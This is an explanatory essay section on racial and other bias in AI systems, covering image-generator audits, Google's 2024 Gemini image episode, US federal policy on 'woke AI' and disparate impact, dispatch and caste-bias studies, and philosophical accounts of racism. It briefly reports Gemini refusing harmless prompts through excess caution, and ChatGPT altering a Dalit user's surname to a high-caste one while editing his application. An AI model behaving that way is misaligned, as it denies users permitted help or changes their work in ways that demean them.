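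These audits show that better image quality has not by itself made the people generators depict by default more varied. They cannot show whether racial bias in pictures of particular occupations has shrunk since 2022, because Balestri's prompts named no occupation and *Newer Is Not Fairer* did not measure race.

### Google's Gemini in February 2024

Google's earlier attempt to make its pictures more varied had embarrassed the company. In early February 2024, it added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that could create pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon shared pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with examples of Gemini apparently refusing to draw white people. Google suspended the feature's ability to create pictures of people on 22 February.

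The next day, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) apologized in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* and described two faults. The first was that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", as quoted by Businessworld. The second was that Gemini had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

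Google wanted Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*. The company did not want this to override specific requests. 9to5Google's *Google explains how it got Gemini image generation ‘wrong’* quotes two of Google's examples of such requests, "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog".

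Developers can make an image generator depict a wider range of races and genders by adding words to the user's prompt before the model receives it. Users of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 found some evidence of this in 2022, when they asked for a person holding a sign and some of the signs read "black" or "female", words the users had not typed. The invented examples below show how a rule that adds a random race and gender to every prompt can go wrong.

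| The user types | The image model receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor | A doctor, South Asian woman | A plausible doctor |
| A German soldier in 1943 | A German soldier in 1943, Black man | A false picture of history |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | A white veterinarian with a dog, Black woman | A contradictory request |

In the second row, the image model follows its instructions correctly. The rule is wrong because it treats a prompt that doesn't mention race as leaving race open, although the date and the army largely determine it. A better rule would check the context first, but a check that is too sensitive could cause Google's second fault by blocking the veterinarian prompt because it contains the word "white".

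Google blamed the first fault on "tuning", which could mean hidden additions to users' prompts, further training or both. Further training could cause this fault if developers rewarded varied pictures but included too few examples where variety is wrong.

Gemini can generate images of people again, and in Balestri's audit almost all of the people it generated were white. Whatever correction Google used in 2024 had no visible effect on those images. However, Balestri used the developer interface, and the chatbot may add its own instructions, so its results could differ.

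### What should "a surgeon" look like?

The historical record gives a standard for depicting a German soldier in 1943, but a generic prompt has several possible standards, and they conflict. Suppose a country's surgeons are 70% group A, 20% group B and 10% group C. The table shows what 100 pictures of "a surgeon" would contain under three standards. Under the "even chance" standard, half the pictures show someone from the user's own group, and the other groups share the rest equally.

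| Standard | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present statistics | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Equal shares | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Even chance, user from group A | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Even chance, user from group C | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The best reason for image generators to match the current racial makeup of each occupation is that the pictures then don't mislead anyone about who does the work. If most surgeons come from one group because medical schools excluded everyone else, showing all groups equally often would hide the effect of that exclusion. But a developer has to choose which country and year to match, and US figures would be an odd guide for a user in Kenya.

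Showing each racial group equally often in pictures of a job avoids teaching that the job belongs to one group, which matters if a school uses the pictures to encourage children to consider medicine. But the result depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If there are three groups, splitting one of them in two would raise its combined share from a third to a half.

If an image generator gave each user's own group an even chance of appearing, people from small minorities could see themselves in the pictures as often as everyone else does. This standard comes close to Google's stated aim of serving users around the world. However, a company would have to ask for or infer each user's race to apply it, and users of different races would get pictures with different racial mixes from the same prompt.

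The early audits mostly compared pictures with labour statistics, while *Newer Is Not Fairer* also tested for equal numbers of men and women. A model that drew software developers as 56% white would pass a comparison with labour statistics but fail a test for equal shares. The choice of standard matters less for the most extreme results, because a model that draws a generic person as white 96% of the time fails all three.

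No single standard suits both a report on the medical workforce and a careers poster, and the prompt "a surgeon" could be for either. A visible setting would let the user choose the standard. Showing several pictures at once would also help, because a single picture cannot reflect a distribution.

### From Gemini to federal purchasing

Conservative critics saw the Gemini pictures as evidence that technology companies put diversity ahead of accuracy. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described pictures that often downplayed or ignored white people. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "destructive" ideologies in AI. One of its examples is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including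 Vikings, when users asked for pictures.

The 2025 executive order on "woke AI" in the federal government requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires historical accuracy and objectivity. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order therefore seems to treat a hidden addition to a prompt more severely than a visible setting. It allows exceptions for national security systems, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025).

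The order uses image generation as one of its examples, but it defines the models it covers as those that generate language. It would therefore cover a chatbot that also generates images, but may not cover a separate image generator. Its principle of historical accuracy would clearly rule out Gemini's images of Nazi soldiers, which Google also considered a mistake. The principle gives little guidance on a prompt such as "a surgeon", for which a model's unadjusted output also favours some groups over others.

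The order was still in force in autumn 2026, but agencies were applying it differently. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance is mandatory under a Pentagon memo of 20 October, which also supplies standard contract language. The General Services Administration, which handles much civilian purchasing, adopted a milder clause that became mandatory on 19 October. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that the agency removed most of the wording about "unbiased AI principles" after public comments. Contractors must still supply related test documents on request, and the government may check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but objected that nobody knows exactly what that phrase means.

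### The race people give to AI

People also attribute a race to AI itself. Cave and Dihal (2020) argued that films, stock pictures and humanoid robots mostly portray intelligent machines as white. According to a University of Cambridge summary, they traced this to a long history of associating intelligence, professionalism and power with white people. Dihal warned that people might trust such machines too readily, which could harm those who are not white.

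Whereas Cave and Dihal analysed culture, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026) surveyed 459 US adults, in equal numbers white, Black, Asian and Hispanic, for *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked participants which racial group they associated with each of six technologies, including AI, a chatbot and a self-driving car. On average, participants chose white for 72% of the technologies, according to Dolan (2026) in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*.

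A list of races might push people to pick one, so the researchers let another 465 adults answer in their own words. These participants named a race for 75% of the technologies, and the race was white in 71% of those answers, or only about 53% of all answers.

The association was correlated with greater trust in AI's recommendations. In another test, participants gave a system tasks that were less intellectually demanding when it was described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than when an identical system was described as trained on data from white adults or from unspecified people. Advertising more diverse training data could therefore lead some customers to underrate a product.

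Giving a system a visible race can have a different effect. In an experiment described in George Washington University's *Black AI Bots Perceived As More Competent and Human*, participants negotiated a hotel price with a Black, white or Asian avatar, and rated the Black one the most competent and the most human. Both results could be right, because participants in the other study judged technologies without a face.

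## How racial discrimination differs from other kinds

The faults that produce racial bias can also harm people because of their sex, age or disability. A hiring model that learns from a young, white workforce may rank both older and Black applicants lower. But an auditor can't simply reuse a test for racial bias on a different group, because some characteristics are harder to infer from other data, and the law protects them in different ways.

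### Race compared with other grounds

In a segregated city, a postcode predicts race well, but it is almost useless for predicting sex because women and men mostly live in the same neighbourhoods. Families also pass on wealth or the lack of it, so an applicant's finances can reflect discrimination against their grandparents. Age differs from race because a rule that disadvantages people over 60 affects most people for part of their lives. A graduation year often reveals someone's age. Disability has no comparable proxy, since it covers conditions as different as deafness and depression.

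People can change their religion, but strangers often guess it from names and clothing that also suggest ethnicity. People can also change class, at least in principle. US law does not generally prohibit class discrimination, and in *San Antonio v. Rodriguez* (1973) the Supreme Court declined to review discrimination by wealth as strictly as discrimination by race. A lender can therefore refuse people because they are poor, unless someone shows a link to race or another protected ground.

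In South Asia, people inherit a place in a ranked order of castes, which has traditionally limited whom they marry and what work they do. The journalist Isabel Wilkerson argued in *Caste* (2020) that the United States also has a caste system, with race as its visible marker. The sociologist Oliver Cox had rejected this comparison in 1948 because he traced American racism to the exploitation of labour under capitalism. For auditors, the main practical difference between caste and race is that caste can often be inferred from a surname but not usually from a photograph.

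### What US law allows

| | Race | Sex | Religion | Age (40 and over) | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court scrutiny when government treats people differently | Strict | Intermediate | Strict | Minimal | Minimal |
| Can an employer make it a job qualification? | No | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Only if the job requires an ability |
| Must an employer adjust for the individual? | No | For pregnancy | Yes | No | Yes |
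| Can applicants claim disparate impact? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Courts disagree | Yes |

Under strict scrutiny, a government that distinguishes by race must show that it needs to do so for a compelling purpose. If it distinguishes by sex, it must show that doing so is substantially related to an important purpose, which is easier. Suppose a state agency finds that its model underrates both Black applicants and women, and adds points to their scores to correct this. The correction for race would face the stricter test, even though the error was the same.

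The Civil Rights Act lets employers hire by sex, religion or national origin in the rare cases where the business requires it, but it has no such exception for race. A gym, for example, may be able to hire only women as attendants in the women's changing room, and could set its recruitment software to consider only women for the job.

Federal age discrimination law protects only people aged 40 and over, and an employer may prefer older workers to younger ones. Courts disagree about whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims based on age, because the relevant passage of the law does not mention applicants, while the matching passage in the law on race discrimination does. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that applicants cannot bring such claims. In the Workday case, Judge Rita Lin ruled in March 2026 that they can, according to HR Dive (2026). Workday had argued that Congress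 tried and failed to extend the law to applicants. Lin replied that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments, and she found the EEOC's long-standing view persuasive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

Disability law requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for the individual, and group statistics can't show whether they have. Suppose 1,000 disabled applicants and 9,000 others play a hiring game, and 60% of each group pass. The impact ratio is 1.00. But suppose 20 of the disabled applicants have a hand tremor. If the game rewards fast clicking, all 20 may fail. The employer has a duty to offer them another way to show their ability, and the overall pass rate doesn't show whether it did.

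A disability claim can also be hard to bring. Lin at first dismissed the claim of a cancer survivor with asthma because the plaintiffs had not explained how Workday's software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. The plaintiffs then alleged that the software used gaps in employment and signs of medical leave, which can act as proxies for illness. GPA's *[US] Judge denies Workday’s application to dismiss hiring bias allegations* (2026) reports that she let the disability claims proceed in June.

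### Religion, gender and race in emergency calls

Some US emergency call centres already use AI to sort non-emergency calls. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 language models would give urgent calls a different priority depending on the people involved. The models chose a priority level from 1 (no police response needed) to 5 (immediate specialized response).

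The researchers wrote 15 pairs of call transcripts, five each for religion, race and gender. In the religion pairs, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other did not. In the race pairs, one caller described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. The gender pairs compared a woman with a man. Each model classified every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, with small changes to the caller's opening and closing words, for a total of 19,800 answers.

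The table shows the average size of the shift in priority, ignoring its direction. A shift of 0.2 amounts to moving one call in five by one level.

| Cue | English | Mandarin | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.193 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 | 0.117 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.082 |

The paper states that the three cues ranked in the same order in both languages, but its figures show a larger effect for race than for gender in English. An audit in one language could therefore lead a police force to worry about the wrong problem.

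Nearly all the shifts occurred in calls where the right priority was unclear. In the nine ambiguous scenarios, such as a man loitering near a monument, the average shift was 0.207. In the six that described violence in progress, it was 0.015, because the models almost always chose the priority level for violent events.

The direction of the shift varied too. When a man left a bag in a subway station, signs that he was Muslim raised the priority by 0.39 levels in English. When a man with a backpack stood near a monument, the same signs lowered it by 0.23, mainly because a few models reacted strongly, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered it by 1.67. When a caller reported being followed home at night, describing the follower as Black lowered the priority by 0.22 in English. Shifts in either direction can do harm, because a higher priority can send armed officers to an innocent man and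 a lower one can leave a frightened caller waiting.

Guey and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models more carefully about race than about religion, but they did not test this. The ranking may also come from the choice of calls, since an abandoned bag, unlike a stolen bicycle, evokes terrorism. The race pairs also do not isolate race, because the transcript that mentions a Black man describes the suspect in more detail than the other one does. A third version with a white man would have been a useful comparison. The religious cues included turbans, which many Americans associate with Sikhs or with South Asians generally, so some of the effect attributed to religion may be a response to ethnicity.

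### Caste bias in GPT-5

In October 2025, MIT Technology Review published a test of caste bias in OpenAI's GPT-5. It used 105 sentences that Khyati Khandelwal and colleagues at Oxford had collected, each with a blank to fill with "Brahmin" or "Dalit". Brahmins are traditionally the highest-ranked group, and others treated Dalits as "untouchable". GPT-5 chose the stereotypical answer for 80 of the 105 sentences, or 76%. It completed sentences about learned men with "Brahmin" and sentences about sewage cleaners with "Dalit".

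Random choices would have matched the stereotype about half the time, so chance does not explain the result. GPT-5 could also have declined to answer, but according to the magazine it almost never did, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o refused to complete a large share of the same sentences. Still, a model that completes such a sentence may be repeating what people commonly say. The magazine also reported that when Dhiraj Singha, a sociologist from a Dalit background, asked ChatGPT to improve the English in a fellowship application, it replaced his surname with Sharma, a name associated with high castes.

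OpenAI has since released newer models, to which these results may not apply. An American audit that used only Black and white names would have missed the problem in any of them. India's constitution forbids caste discrimination. US federal law doesn't name caste, although claimants can argue that it falls under race or national origin. Seattle banned caste discrimination explicitly in 2023.

### One protected ground, or a system with its own history?

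Many lawyers and computer scientists treat race as one protected ground among several. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* describes disparate treatment and disparate impact as a single framework for all legally protected groups. It also describes technical remedies that apply to any disadvantaged group. Developers can rebalance the training data, build fairness into the model's training, or adjust its outputs.

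The best-known legal analysis of this kind is *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. They explained how a model can disadvantage any protected group through its training data, input features, proxies and the choice of what to predict. They also doubted that US employment law would catch most of these problems, since an employer can often defend a model by showing that it predicts something relevant to the job. If the data accurately record an unequal society, there may be no technical error to correct. Courts and legislators would then have to decide whether discrimination law should only stop unequal treatment or also reduce inequality between groups.

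Other scholars treat racism as a system that has changed form over time. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin coined the term "New Jim Code" in *Race After Technology* (2019), after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South. She argues that technology can deepen racial hierarchies while appearing neutral or even promising to reduce them. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) describes a 2011 Google search for "black girls" that returned mostly pornography. Google later changed those results, but Noble argues more broadly that a search engine funded by advertising reproduces the power of those who pay for it and build it.

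*Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (Watson-Daniels, 2024) applies the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's account of four ways people make racial inequality seem reasonable without mentioning race. They can appeal to equal opportunity while ignoring who was excluded in the past, treat segregation as natural, blame a group's culture, or concede that racism exists but deny that it matters much. For example, a developer who treats postcodes as neutral facts may be overlooking the housing policies that decided who could live where.

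These ideas help explain where a disparity came from, but they are harder to turn into a test. Watson-Daniels acknowledges this difficulty with Benjamin's book, which covers technologies as different as robots and search engines. Recognizing one of Bonilla-Silva's patterns in an argument doesn't prove the argument wrong. Someone who defends a single risk threshold for all defendants may be ignoring history and still be right that separate thresholds would be unfair.

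### Can software be racist?

The philosopher Jorge Garcia argued in *The Heart of Racism* (1996) that racism consists of ill will or disregard towards people because of their race. On this account, an AI system can't be racist in itself, because it doesn't care about anyone, but the people who build or use it can be. A manager who learned that a tool rejected qualified Black applicants and kept using it out of indifference to them would be racist in this sense.

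In 1967, the activists Stokely Carmichael and Charles Hamilton used the term "institutional racism" to describe how the ordinary working of institutions keeps Black people at a disadvantage, even when no individual means them harm. By this definition, a model can be part of racism regardless of anyone's intentions. Watson-Daniels adds that searching for racist individuals can distract researchers from the rules and institutions that produce the harm.

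The two sides mostly disagree about what the word "racism" means, since both can accept that a model harms Black people. But the choice of definition affects whom people hold responsible. Garcia's definition points to particular people's attitudes, while the institutional definition points to an organization's practices, which may need to change even if everyone meant well.

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, meaning that it treats them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act does this depends on its social meaning, not on the intent behind it. Seating pupils by the first letter of their surname is harmless, but seating them by race demeans Black pupils because of the history of segregation, even if the head teacher had an innocent reason.

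The social meaning of a risk score is less clear when the person never sees it. Hellman's later work on "compounding injustice" fits such cases better. She argues that people have a reason, though not always a decisive one, to avoid decisions that worsen the effects of an earlier injustice. An insurer that charges someone more because past discrimination left them in poor health may be using accurate data, but it adds to the original wrong.

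### Groups that only an algorithm recognizes

A model can also disadvantage groups that neither society nor the law recognizes. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, gives dog owners, video gamers and users of a particular web browser as examples. If a lender's model links a certain browser to missed payments, it may reject applicants who use that browser. Those applicants usually have no claim under discrimination law unless browser choice is a proxy for a protected ground.

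Wachter argues that such groups still deserve protection because people can't avoid a criterion they don't know about, can't understand or can't control, so it limits them much as a characteristic they were born with would. Her proposal focuses on each person's ability to plan their life and seek a loan or job on fair terms, rather than on a group's history. But someone refused a loan because of their browser has not suffered the same wrong as a Black applicant harmed when a lender's use of postcodes renews the effects of housing segregation, even if both should be protected.

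### One hiring tool, several judgements

Suppose a company trains a hiring tool to find applicants who play computer games the way its 50 best-paid staff do, and 45 of those staff are white. The tool recommends 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. After the developer retrains it to narrow the gap, it recommends 58% and 55%, a ratio of 0.95.

On the general view of protected grounds, the first version needs a justification because it fails the four-fifths rule. The second version passes, and the company should run the same check for sex and age. Under Barocas and Selbst's analysis, however, the company might successfully defend even the first version by showing that high scorers perform well.

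Scholars who study racism as a system would object to the second version too, because it still uses a mostly white group as its model of a good employee. They would ask why so few Black staff reached those salaries, and the answer might lead the company to change how it promotes people or to drop the tool. Under Hellman's argument, the company has a reason not to use any game that penalizes caution applicants learned in poverty, if past discrimination caused that poverty. Wachter would also ask whether rejected applicants, of any race, could find out what the games measured and do anything about it.

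The US Justice Department's current position, by contrast, could make the retraining unlawful. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), even a seemingly neutral action is intentional discrimination against the group it disadvantages if it is taken to change the racial balance. On that reading, the company would be safer keeping the first version, provided it had a rational business purpose.

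These views agree only in simpler cases, such as when low scorers do the job as well as high scorers. None of the views would then justify keeping the games. If the scores did predict performance, the views would disagree about how much a company owes to people disadvantaged by earlier discrimination, and more data would not settle that.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for federally funded programmes that December. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) lists similar rules from the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor departments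 between May and July 2026. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes the health department's final rule.

The EEOC's June 2026 enforcement plan prioritizes intentional discrimination, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact* reports that when a complaint alleges both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, staff investigate only the intentional discrimination. In October, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

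The government argues mainly that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes employers to make decisions by race. The Office of Legal Counsel illustrates this with *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself racial discrimination. The Office concludes that disparate impact should count only as evidence of likely intent. It would also require claimants to prove that a specific practice caused the gap and that the employer could have used an equally effective alternative with less disparity.

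*Ricci* shows that employers do face pressure, but the law already limited how they could respond. The court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. A company can also reduce a gap by removing a test that doesn't predict performance, which helps good candidates of every race.

A focus on intent would rule out most claims about AI, because intent is hard to prove in these cases. The other requirements would also be hard to meet. To show that another model would work as well with less disparity, applicants would need data and test results that vendors usually keep private, as the plaintiffs suing Workday have found.

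Fourteen state attorneys general argue in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, published in September 2026, that the president and federal agencies can't rewrite laws that Congress passed. They also argue that disparate-impact rules expose disguised discrimination and unconscious prejudice. A group of former EEOC leaders has also responded to the Justice Department's opinion, which they see as a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

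The consumer finance regulator argues that the credit discrimination law never allowed disparate-impact claims. Brad Lipton, a former official there, told Bloomberg Government that the regulator's new rule invites big banks and technology firms to discriminate by race. Fair housing groups and two companies have sued to overturn the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend it during the case, so it took effect on 21 July 2026, and both sides will file arguments until January 2027. Spencer Fane's *HUD Moves to Dismantle Its Disparate Impact Framework* describes the housing department's proposal to drop its own disparate-impact rule and leave the question to the courts.

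The effect of the retreat depends on who else can sue. Job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Civil Rights Act. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules for federally funded programmes, which include most hospitals. When a hospital's algorithm passed over patients because it predicted cost instead of illness, they depended on federal agencies to enforce those rules. Such patients must now rely mainly on state law. Many states have been writing disparate impact into their own laws, according to Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*.

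In July 2026, the National Law Review noted that the government still wanted employers to keep data on race, because unequal results can also help prove intent. Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the EEOC voted 2–1 in December to stop requiring companies to report the race and sex of their workers. The agency had used those reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Without them, it will have less evidence of discrimination, including the intentional kind it has made its priority.
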